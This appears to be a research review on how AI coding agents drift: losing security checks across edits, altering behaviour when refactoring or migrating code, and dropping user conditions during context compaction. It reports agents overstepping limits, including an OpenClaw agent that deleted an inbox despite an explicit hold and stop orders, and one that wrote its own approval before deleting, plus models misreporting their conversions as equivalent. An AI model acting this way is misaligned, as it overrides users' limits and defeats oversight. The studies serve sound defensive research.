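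One of the tasks that Fable 5.1 solved securely comes from the compiler for Vyper, a programming language. When the compiler copies an array, it must copy the data before storing the new length. If it stores the length first, a program that copies an array onto itself can pass bounds checks it should fail and then write outside the array. Haynes notes that swapping those two lines back would leave every functional test in the project passing.

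The fixes are public, so a model may remember them. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that Endor Labs removes solutions that an agent copied from the project's history or recalled from training. With recalled solutions left in, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% on security, above Fable 5.1's 41.3%. The company also leaves out tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess.

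Neither version of SusVibes can show that models write less secure code than people do, because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that human developers had got wrong. The original human code would score zero on security. The low scores also come from features with a known security pitfall, which most code doesn't have. Scores are also low on *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark that recreates the situations in which developers introduced vulnerabilities. The best agent produced code that was both correct and secure for 23.8% of the tasks.

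### Losing conditions one round at a time

People who program with a model often ask for one change after another, and each round starts from the output of the last. If the request is for faster code, removing a bounds check can help, because the check takes time on every call and makes no difference to valid input. Tests that use only valid input will still pass. The model has little reason to keep the check unless the prompt requires it, a test fails without it, or the model already tends to preserve such checks. The next round starts from code without the check, and the model may have no sign that it ever existed.

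Small risks add up over many rounds. Suppose each round has a probability q of removing a given condition, independently of the other rounds, and no later round restores it. The condition then survives n rounds with probability

(1 − q)^n

If q is 5%, the condition survives ten rounds about 60% of the time. A program with five such conditions keeps all of them only about 8% of the time.

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested repeated editing on ten security-critical programs in C and Java. Static analysers, which inspect code without running it, and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in these programs. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of prompt, without human intervention between rounds, which produced 400 versions. The prompts asked for more speed, new features, better security or simply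 better code.

Programs averaged 2.1 flaws after the first round and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The programs started with none, so this increase must be relative to an early round, not the original code. Requests for features led to 158 distinct flaws, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to 67 and requests for security to 38. Even when asked to improve security, GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own or used them incorrectly.

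In one chain of requests for speed, the model removed the bounds check from a safe memory function in the first round. By the seventh, it had written its own memory manager, which used memory after releasing it. In a chain of requests for features, the model first added a cache to a login function, which created a timing leak, and in the sixth round it added storage that was open to database attacks. Removing the bounds check is drift, but the flaws in the storage code came with a feature the user had asked for, so part of the overall increase in flaws comes from the program growing. Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% rise in complexity was associated with about 14% more flaws.

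Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment with 24 short programs in Python and Java. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of prompt, which gave 96 chains. The static analyser Semgrep found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains. The rate was 52.8% when the prompts asked for new features, 44.5% when they were vague, 38.2% when they asked for speed and 28.6% when they asked for security hardening. These four figures are best read as approximate, because none matches a whole number of chains out of 24 and they average 41.0%, not the overall 43.7%.

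The researchers then tested three other models, counting only serious flaws. 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. About 3% of GPT-5-Nano's rounds increased the number of flaws. If those rounds were spread at random, about 27% of ten-round chains would contain at least one, but only 10.5% ended up worse. Either the bad rounds clustered in a few chains or, contrary to the formula's assumption, later rounds removed some of the flaws.

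### Protecting the checks during editing

Static analysers look mainly for known dangerous patterns, so they can miss the removal of a defence. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user asked the model to "simplify the code" and it deleted a function called `validate_user_input`. The database queries were still written in a safe form, so neither of two analysers reported a new flaw. The deletion removed one of two layers of protection and may not be exploitable by itself. In another example, the model responded to a request for an administrator shortcut by adding a path around the permission checks, which is plainly dangerous.

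To count such losses, Chen and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, review the code before and after ten rounds. They used it to compare ways of protecting code that GPT-5-Nano was editing. Their own system, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, first lists the parts of the program that matter for security, such as validation functions and permission checks. It finds them by name, by typical code patterns and by tracing how user input reaches sensitive operations. It then accepts a revision only if

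- the tests pass;
- static analysis finds no additional serious flaws;
- the change stays below a size limit;
- the most important protected parts are still there.

After a rejection, the system gives the model the reason and lets it try again.

| Method | Chains with more security problems, according to the model reviewer |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | 12.5% |
| Security guidance in the prompt | 10.4% |
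| Accept only revisions that pass the tests | 22.9% |
| Accept only revisions with no new static-analysis findings | 20.8% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 2.1% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that static analysis made things worse because the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. But the increase could be chance. The percentages fit 96 chains per method, which would mean that 20 chains got worse with static analysis and 12 without any protection. The drop from 12 chains to two is more convincing, though it was measured on only one small model and relied on another model's judgement.

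With SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, however, the model completed 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% when nothing could reject them. The protection also depends on what SCAFFOLD-CEGIS records about each protected part. If it recorded only a function's name and inputs, it would not detect that someone had deleted the final slash from a path check inside that function.

### When a request for security changes the task

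Asking for security can cause drift in the opposite direction. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) gave 424 Python tasks built around risky operations to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some tasks explicitly asked for an unsafe construct, such as `eval`, which runs any text as code. The researchers varied the general instructions before each task, from basic formatting rules to warnings about malicious users.

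The researchers checked 15 tasks by hand to see whether the models had kept the constructs each task required. Under the basic instructions, GPT-4o removed or replaced a required construct in three tasks. When the instructions stressed security, it did so in nine or ten. For Llama, the count rose from one to three or four. One common substitute for `eval` accepts a plain list such as `[1, 2]` but rejects an expression such as `len([1, 2])`, so a calculator built on it would fail on ordinary requests.

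Many developers would welcome a safer construct if the model told them about it. Here the instructions allowed only code, so the model could have mentioned the change only in a code comment. The instructions to write secure code also conflicted with tasks that required unsafe code, and a model that replaced `eval` followed the security instructions but not the task. Fifteen tasks of this unusual kind can't show how often models make such replacements in normal programming.

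In return, the code became only slightly safer. The share of GPT-4o's programs with at least one reported weakness fell from 76.3% to 72.0%. The remaining problems were milder, with high-severity findings falling from 20.8% to 13.6% of those Bandit reported.

Functional tests sometimes catch this kind of change, because it can affect ordinary inputs. *AppSec Core* describes 23 tasks from the DualGauge benchmark in which adding security requirements made the code secure. In seven of them, the code then failed a functional test because it enforced a rule the test wasn't written for. A developer still has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

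## Behaviour changed when models refactor or modernise code

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, usually to make it simpler, faster or easier to maintain. Unlike a repair or a new feature, it should change only effects such as speed. If the old and new versions handle any permitted input differently, the behaviour has drifted. Refactoring therefore directly tests how well models preserve meaning while editing.

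### How differential fuzzing works

A fuzzer is a program that generates large numbers of test inputs. Differential fuzzing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. The original program's results serve as the right answers, so nobody has to write them down.

The difficult part is generating inputs that the program permits. Suppose a function takes a sorted list and the length of that list. Random bytes would mostly produce unsorted lists with the wrong lengths, and two correct versions may handle those differently. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, dealt with this in four steps:

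1. GPT-4 reads an example input and, where there is one, a description of the task. It then writes rules for turning a fuzzer's raw bytes into valid inputs, such as sorting the list and setting the second argument to its length.
2. The researchers check the rules by hand.
3. A fuzzer called Atheris generates 2,000 inputs for a function, or 1,000 for a complete program, which takes longer to run.
4. Both versions run on every input, and a script compares their outputs.

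The refactoring passes if D ∩ I = ∅, where I is the set of generated inputs and D is again the set of inputs on which the versions differ. The condition for a test suite is the same, with T in place of I. But the generated set is usually much larger than T, and nobody chose its inputs individually with the program's normal use in mind.

### Refactorings by six models

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) applied this method to GPT-4o and five openly available models. Each model rewrote 364 reference solutions twice, once to make them faster and once to make them simpler. The solutions came from three standard sets of Python problems: HumanEval and MBPP, which contain functions, and APPS, which contains complete programs. The researchers told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not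 improve it safely.

This produced 4,368 refactorings, of which 3,538 compiled and ran without timing out. Of these, 933 (26%) gave a different output from the original on at least one generated input. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 19%, and Codestral the highest, at 35%. Requests to simplify and requests to optimise had nearly the same rate, although simplifying usually takes smaller changes.

| Problem set | Average tests per problem | Refactorings | Not equivalent | Not equivalent but passed the tests |
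| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 |

The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 changed programs, or about 22%. APPS has the most tests per problem, but its tests missed a slightly larger share than the others. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that its extra tests may mostly exercise the same paths through the code.

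A developer who accepts any refactoring that passes the tests needs to know what share of the passing ones have drifted. The tests removed most of the drift, but if all 2,605 refactorings with no detected difference also passed, then about 7% of the passing refactorings (202 of 2,807) still behaved differently.

The study doesn't classify the differences by severity, so a mismatch could be a wrong answer on ordinary input or an odd result in a corner case that no caller would reach. The models are also well behind current ones, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the open models have only 13 to 32 billion parameters.

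### What fuzzing can miss

The sampling formula for random tests applies here too. If the fuzzer picked its 2,000 inputs independently, it would have a 95% chance of finding a difference only if at least about 0.15% of the inputs it could generate revealed one. Many fuzzers improve on this by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches and varying the inputs that reach something new. But this doesn't help much when a dangerous input runs the same lines as a harmless one. In the file server example, `../files-private/key` takes only branches that `report.txt` or `../../etc/passwd` has already taken.

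Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, measured how often a fuzzer of this improved kind misses a difference. Their tool has a language model write the input generator, then tries the generator on 100 random byte strings and sends any errors back to the model for repair. They tested it on 500 pairs of Python or Java programs, using the problem sets' own tests as the reference. Half the pairs differed by one small deliberate edit, and the tool caught every edit that the reference tests could detect. The other half contained two separately written solutions, and the tool caught 92% of the pairs that the reference tests distinguished. In the remaining 8%, an ordinary test revealed a difference that the fuzzer's inputs did not, even though those inputs covered on average 96% of the branches in the Python reference programs and 99% in the Java ones.

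The tool compares only returned values or printed output, so it would miss a refactoring that stopped the code from writing to an audit log. It also counts two versions as agreeing if both fail, even with different errors.

Requiring valid inputs also leaves a gap in security testing. *DIFUZZI* treats an input as valid if the original program finishes normally, and has the model repair any generator that produces other inputs. If a program rejects malicious requests by raising an error, the repaired generator will tend to avoid those requests. Only eight of about 459,000 generated inputs made an original program fail. A refactoring that deleted the check for malicious requests could therefore match the original on nearly every input the fuzzer tried.

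Both versions must also accept the same calls before they can be compared. *SemaDiff* (2026) points out that existing and automatically generated tests often fail to compile or run on both sides of a refactoring. If an edit renames a function or reorders its arguments, somebody has to write an adapter first.

### The same text in another language

Modernising code often means moving it to another language or a newer version of the same one. A model can cause drift by copying an expression exactly, because the expression may mean something different in the new language or version.

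*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an article from the security company Trail of Bits, describes asking Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds one to an integer. All three produced a Python function containing `return n + 1`. An integer in C has a maximum value, commonly 2,147,483,647, and C doesn't define what happens when a program adds one to it. Python returns the next larger number.

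The two functions are equivalent if no caller passes the maximum, but the translation breaks any other code that relies on a particular compiler wrapping the number round. The C function alone doesn't show which case applies, so the example reflects missing information as much as a mistake by the models. Python 2 and Python 3 make a clearer comparison because both define the results of ordinary arithmetic.

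### Converting Python 2 to Python 3

Reddy and colleagues wrote 60 Python 2 functions of at most ten lines each. Eleven models converted every function under three differently worded prompts, which gave 1,980 conversions. The functions came in three groups of 20:

| Group | Example | Conversions that changed behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic traps | Dividing one integer by another | 39.7% |
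| Syntactic changes | Calling `has_key`, which Python 3 removed | 12.7% |
| Controls | Adding two numbers | 7.0% |

Code in the syntactic group usually fails visibly if the model leaves it alone. The semantic traps run in both languages but can give different results. Division is the clearest case. Suppose a function returns `n / 2`, and a model copies that line into Python 3:

| n | Python 2 | Python 3 | Ordinary comparison | Comparison that includes type |
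| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | different | different |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | same | different |
| 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | same | same |

Python 2 rounds down when it divides two integers, but Python 3 keeps the fraction. Replacing `n / 2` with `n // 2` restores the old result when `n` is 5 or 4, but not when it is 5.0, because `5.0 // 2` is 2.0 and the original returned 2.5. The right conversion depends on what callers pass in, which may not be clear from a short function.

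The row for 4 shows why the comparison must include types. With ordinary equality, a test suite that used only even numbers would pass. When Reddy and colleagues repeated their analysis with ordinary equality, measured drift in the semantic traps fell from 39.7% to about 26.7%, so about a third of the drift was a change of type alone. They illustrate the missed drift with 5/2, but 2 and 2.5 differ under either comparison. Ordinary equality misses cases like 4/2, where only the type changes. Such a change matters only if later code depends on the type, for instance when it writes the number to a file in a fixed format.

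Numeric traps were the hardest, with drift in 57% of conversions. Traps involving lazy evaluation, where a program computes values only when they are needed, followed at 21%. In Python 2, for example, `map` applies a function to every item and returns a list. In Python 3 it returns an object that can be read only once, so code that loops over the result twice gets no items the second time.

All three prompts asked the models to keep the behaviour the same, but a small core of numeric functions still drifted for at least eight of the 11 models under every prompt. The models also tended to fail on the same functions, which suggests that the difficulty lies largely in the task.

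### Asking the models to review their conversions

Reddy and colleagues then gave each model the original functions with its own conversions and asked whether the behaviour was the same, without mentioning that the model had written the new code. The models approved 83 (31.7%) of the 262 semantic-trap conversions that had drifted.

The study labels the models M1 to M11. Each attempted 60 conversions of semantic traps and 60 of controls, so its percentages translate into these counts:

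| Model | Drift in traps | Drift in controls | Drifted traps it approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | 25 (41.7%) | 0 | 25 (100%) |
| M2 | 35 (58.3%) | 0 | 27 (77.1%) |
| M3 | 15 (25.0%) | 3 (5.0%) | 0 |
| M4 | 22 (36.7%) | 0 | 18 (81.8%) |
| M5 | 39 (65.0%) | 23 (38.3%) | 0 |
| M6 | 34 (56.7%) | 2 (3.3%) | 7 (20.6%) |
| M7 | 22 (36.7%) | 0 | 0 |
| M8 | 23 (38.3%) | 0 | 6 (26.1%) |
| M9 | 9 (15.0%) | 1 (1.7%) | 0 |
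| M10 | 9 (15.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| M11 | 29 (48.3%) | 17 (28.3%) | 0 |

The paper's text gives a lower range of drift rates (5.6% to 46.7%) than its table, and lists five models with no misses where the table has six. The table is more reliable because its columns add up to the paper's totals of 262 and 83.

Three models, M1, M2 and M4, account for 70 of the 83 mistaken approvals. In one review, M1 correctly explained that dividing two integers gives an integer in Python 2 and a floating-point number in Python 3, but it didn't apply this rule to the code under review. It reasoned that the new code used the same operator, so "the behavior remains the same". Reddy and colleagues saw this pattern in several models, although the three reviews they quote all come from M1.

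M5 and M11 stood out because they drifted often but approved none of their faulty conversions. They also produced 40 of the 46 changes in the control group, where the task was as simple as adding two numbers. The study capped each answer at 700 tokens, so these models may sometimes have run out of room before finishing the code. Incomplete code would count as drift and be easy to reject on review. Without these two models, the control rate falls to about 1% and the trap rate only to 36%, so the main contrast doesn't depend on them.

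The table doesn't show how often the six models with no misses wrongly rejected good conversions. Many of the 11 models were old or small, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, and the newest was GPT-5.1, from 2025. Because the researchers picked the traps for their difficulty, the 39.7% is not an estimate of how often drift occurs in ordinary migrations.

### Whole repositories and newer models

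Refactoring a real project can mean changing dozens of files consistently. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed instructions for 100 refactorings that human developers had carried out and that changed 91.5 files on average. GPT-5.2 kept the project's tests passing at their previous level in 76% of cases, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini in 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. Sonnet tended to run search-and-replace commands across the whole project, while GPT-5.2 made individual edits. GPT-5.2 did better even though it ran the tests less often.

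Tests caught all of these failures, so they are not silent drift. Tests also caught most failures in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where the best agent completed 41.2% of 170 large refactorings. Agents typically changed the central files correctly but did not update other code that depended on them, so the tests failed.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows silent drift more clearly. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to move 20 real projects to a different language, framework, platform or build system. One task was to rewrite a C library in Rust. A set of 130,118 checks, which the migrating agents never saw, recorded how the original projects behaved. If a migration passed all the checks for its project, six other coding agents each had an hour to find a remaining difference through differential testing, choosing the inputs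 themselves. They had to supply a test that passed on the original and failed on the new version every time.

| Outcome | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent did not complete the migration | 180 |
| Complete, but failed at least one recorded check | 252 |
| Passed every check, but another agent found a difference | 60 |
| Nobody found a difference | 28 |

Of the 88 complete migrations that each passed thousands of checks, 60 (68%) behaved differently from the original in at least one case. In ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, an extra space in a request header sent an upload to a different part of the program. In a migrated version of SQLite, a widely used database, changing one setting left behind a temporary file that the original deletes. A library that reads YAML, a format for configuration files, originally accepted a comma as the decimal mark in times, but the new version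 treated the same entry as plain text.

This 68% can't be compared directly with the 7% estimated for short programs, because a large project has many more behaviours to preserve and a single difference was enough to fail a migration. Some of the differences may also be unimportant. For example, the YAML library accepted commas only because of a standard function it used, and its developers may never have intended to guarantee this behaviour.

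The result also depends on which agent looks for differences. Two of the six verifying agents ran Opus 5, and each found a difference in more than half of the migrations, while the other four each found one in about a quarter or less. Without the two Opus 5 agents, 46 migrations would have survived instead of 28. Opus 5 was also the best at the migrations themselves. Verifiers found differences in 22 of its 38 migrations that passed every check, compared with 38 of the other models' 50. Newer models therefore still cause silent drift on large projects. Neither this study nor the other repository studies repeats the short-function experiments, so they can't show how far the rates there have fallen.

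Running every candidate this way takes a lot of resources, and some researchers look for warning signs in the text of the code instead. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) examined 1,455 Java refactorings by models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In 7.3%, another file appeared to call a function that the refactoring had removed or changed. A rough check for altered conditions, error handling and important calls flagged 19.9%. These findings justify a closer look but do not confirm drift. The researchers did not compile the candidates, and of the 65 with conclusive test results, 60 passed.

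*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examines 438 refactoring changes that agents proposed to popular open-source projects. Developers merged 73.5% of them. Of the 322 merged changes, 27 introduced new warnings from Bandit, a security checker for Python. Most of the new warnings in the study concerned risky habits rather than severe vulnerabilities. Bandit doesn't check whether a program still behaves as it did before, so the number of merged changes that altered behaviour is unknown.

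## Conditions lost when a conversation is summarised

Context compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary. The model can then no longer check the summary against the original, whereas after a refactoring the old code usually still exists, and anyone who suspects a change can run both versions. If the summary omits a condition the user set, the model works without it from then on, unless the user repeats it or the model finds it elsewhere, such as in a project file.

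### How compaction works

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is its context window. An agent fills the window quickly, because every email or file it opens joins the history that the model receives at each step. Compaction frees up space in four steps:

1. The agent's software counts the tokens in the history H. It starts compaction when the count ℓ(H) reaches αL, where L is the size of the context window and α is a fraction chosen in advance. Most agents use 90–95%, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026).
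2. A model, usually the one doing the task, receives the history and an instruction to summarise it.
3. The software puts the summary in place of the history.
4. The agent continues from the summary. When the window fills up again, the next summary draws on the previous one, so a condition that is already missing stays missing.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, summarisation shortened histories of about 100,000 tokens by an average factor of 182. These summaries were about as long as those of 10,000-token histories, so longer histories lost a larger share of their content.

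What a summary keeps depends partly on the instruction in step 2. Anthropic's standard prompt asks for anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Deleting the promotional emails is a next step, but waiting for approval is not, and the work can go on without it. Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries lose conditions because a model needs its goal to continue at all, but needs the conditions only to continue correctly. Goals also leave traces outside the conversation. An agent can tell from half-finished code what it was building, but the code won't show that the user asked it to leave another file alone.

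### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost email to an agent built with OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on a user's own computer. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when Yue asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

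Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox without asking. A screenshot described by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, shows Yue sending "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within three minutes. The agent kept going, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

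Yue explained that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue calling the move from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake".

This is Yue's diagnosis, and Yue was not certain of it. Another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replies that they had deleted all such instructions they could find but may have missed some. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop that Yue sent while it was deleting mail.

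### Repeating the incident 100 times

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with 460 emails, mostly from the public archive of the energy company Enron. They told an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The delete function worked, and only the instruction prevented the agent from using it. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then sent only messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion.

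| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
| --- | --- |
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the condition restated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had lost the condition, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it.

These 100 sessions are weaker evidence than 100 independent ones would be because they came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases. The condition survived in only five of those summaries. There were also no sessions that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so part of the rise from 0 to 30 may come from the stage of the task. Deleting is a more natural next step once the agent has a list of suggestions. The comparison between 8% and 37% avoids this problem because all of those sessions had reached the same stage.

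Restating the condition prevented some failures but not all. In one of the 13 that remained, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. The summaries may have contributed by recasting the task as deletion, which a reminder to wait doesn't fully undo.

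### How many conditions survive

To measure the loss more broadly, Wang and colleagues built a test suite, ConPact. They wrote 15 conditions, such as "use metric, not imperial" and an order to draft emails but never send them, and inserted each one into the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings: agents using tools, agents doing online research, and ordinary chat. They then compacted the histories and measured three things.

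Retention is the share of summaries that still state the condition, in any wording. GPT-5.4 judged each summary, and it agreed with a human on all 50 that both checked.

Compliance is how often a model follows the condition after the conversation is summarised. The model receives a new request, such as emailing a colleague, and chooses between two responses, only one of which follows the condition. Even a model that has never seen the condition will choose correctly about half the time, so the raw compliance rate makes a poor summary look better than it is.

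Effective retention corrects for this. Let c₀ be the compliance rate with the full history but no condition in it, c₁ the rate with a summary of a history that did contain the condition, and c₂ the rate when the condition follows the summary, just before the request. Then

effective retention = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₂ − c₀)

Effective retention is 0 if the model complied no more often than if the user had never stated the condition, and 1 if it complied as often as if the user had just stated it. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt in the tool-use setting, c₀ was 46.1%, c₁ was 60.7% and c₂ was 98.4%, so effective retention was about 28%. The summaries kept 36.3% of the conditions.

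Retention varied widely between models, prompts and settings:

| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Average retention across everything the researchers tested was 17%, or about 23% without the two methods that don't write summaries. One of those keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, and both retained almost nothing. The chat test was also harsh, because the researchers made each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summariser could easily treat a condition from the first one as part of a finished topic.

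OpenClaw's prompt has a section for "Constraints & Preferences", which probably explains its lead in the first two settings. But the section didn't help in chat or prevent the losses in the inbox experiment. In another test, the researchers added an instruction to Anthropic's prompt to preserve every lasting condition from the user. Retention in chat rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model.

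Summaries of short histories lost far fewer conditions, retaining about 90% in the tool-use setting when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. Retention also depended on where a condition appeared. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of conditions survived from the first message of a 100,000-token history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the instruction to summarise, which comes at the end. Halving the history raised retention by 23 points for conditions at the start but by only one point for those at the end, which supports their explanation.

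Users can make a condition slightly more likely to survive summarisation by changing how they word it. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded conditions in the tool-use setting. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised this to 22.0%, and also adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 24.1%. Repeating a condition also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

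Wang and colleagues also collected 126 conditions that people had written in real bug reports and feature requests, together with the records of coding agents working on them. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the conditions, yet the model still chose the compliant response in 80–86% of cases after compaction. One method kept fewer than 1% of the conditions and still reached 80%. The model may have inferred the condition from the rest of the history, since the agent had been following it, or the compliant answer may have been easy to guess. The researchers couldn't measure c₀ here because these histories had no version without the condition.

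### Keeping conditions out of the summary

Wang and colleagues' solution is to store the conditions separately. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks whether the message contains an instruction that would still apply several turns later, even after an unrelated question. If so, the model writes it as one sentence in a list. The model is also given the previous reply, so that it can interpret a message like "do that going forward", and the existing list, to avoid duplicates. Each time the conversation is compacted, the software places the list after the summary.

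The list captured 90–95% of the inserted conditions, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

However, the procedure only adds entries, so a condition stays on the list even after the user withdraws it. If the user says "don't act until I tell you to" and later "go ahead", the next summary might drop the approval while the list still includes the instruction to wait. That mistake is safer than deleting the mail, but it would also misstate what the user wants.

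### Does losing the condition cause the violation?

In the inbox experiment, the summaries that lost the condition may have differed from the others in other ways too. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Missing Boundary* by choosing what each summary contained. In one of their simulated workplace tasks, an agent had to deal with a faulty software release. The agent could prepare a rollback to the previous version, but had to wait for the release owner's approval before carrying it out. A tool for carrying out the rollback became available partway through, and the agent could still take the permitted route throughout.

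Five models each did four such tasks five times under three conditions, which gave 100 runs per condition:

| What the agent received | Runs with an unauthorised action |
| --- | --- |
| The full history | 0% |
| A summary that kept the restrictions | 0% |
| A summary that omitted them | 87% |

Since the tasks and tools were the same, this is good evidence that omitting the restrictions caused the violations and that summarising by itself did not. It can't show how often real summaries omit restrictions, because the researchers removed them on purpose. They also chose four tasks with high violation rates from a group of ten. Across all ten, the rate without the restrictions was 62%.

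Even when agents could see all their restrictions, they took an available forbidden action in 9.3% of runs in an earlier experiment with six other tasks.

In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), models wrote the summaries, so the losses were accidental. Seven models worked under rules such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later received a request that would break the rule. With the rule in view, none of them complied. After one compaction, they complied 30% of the time, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When they had been given no rule, they complied 47% of the time. In 81 runs checked by three model judges, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary had kept it and in about 40% of the 63 where the summary had lost it.

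Which model wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than which model ran the agent. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, agents running three different models broke the rule 7–13% of the time. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, an agent running GLM-5.1 broke it 53% of the time. A team that tests only the agent could therefore miss the problem if a different model writes the summaries.

Losing the rule increased violations most where the model had no other reason to refuse. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only six for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Chen also found no increase when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many agents do not compact. This protects rules written by whoever sets up the agent, but not conditions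 that a user adds in conversation.

### Long histories without compaction

A rival explanation is that models pay less attention to an instruction as more text follows it, whether or not anyone summarises the conversation. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage, which found that prohibitions became less effective as conversations grew longer and attributed this to diluted attention.

ConPact supports this explanation too. With the condition still in the first message of an uncompacted history, gpt-oss-120b complied only 59–71% of the time, compared with 93.5–99.7% when the condition came right after a summary. Applying the effective-retention formula to the uncompacted histories gives scores of about 19% to 46%, so much of the condition's influence was lost before any compaction. Two smaller models complied more often with a summary than with the full history. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, complied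 59.8% of the time with a summary and 45.7% with the full history, which was barely above the 44.5% it reached with no condition.

Another of Wang and colleagues' tests gives a rough idea of how much each explanation contributes. They let gpt-oss-120b write its own responses and call tools for six of the conditions:

| What the model received | Compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Full history without the condition | 27.8% |
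| Summary of a history that included the condition | 31.8% |
| Full history with the condition near the start | 73.4% |
| Summary followed by the condition | 99.7% |

Scores were about 26 points lower when the condition was far back in a long history than when it was stated last. Compacting that history lowered them by another 42 points. Both explanations therefore seem to be right, and compaction did more harm in this test.

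Chen tried to rule out the effect of length by showing that GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in an uncompacted history, but that history was only 5,900 tokens long, far below the lengths at which Wang and colleagues saw compliance fall. The success of the separate list doesn't rule out the effect of length either, because the list both restores a missing condition and moves it to the end, where the model is most likely to follow it.

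### Losses in real coding sessions

Results from real sessions are more favourable. Salle and colleagues studied 44 sessions in which people worked with a coding agent and the software compacted the conversation at least once. A model identified 269 user constraints that still applied at that point, and 81% of them survived in the next summary. A second, stricter model put the figure at 75.5%.

The losses depended heavily on the type of instruction. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could touch.

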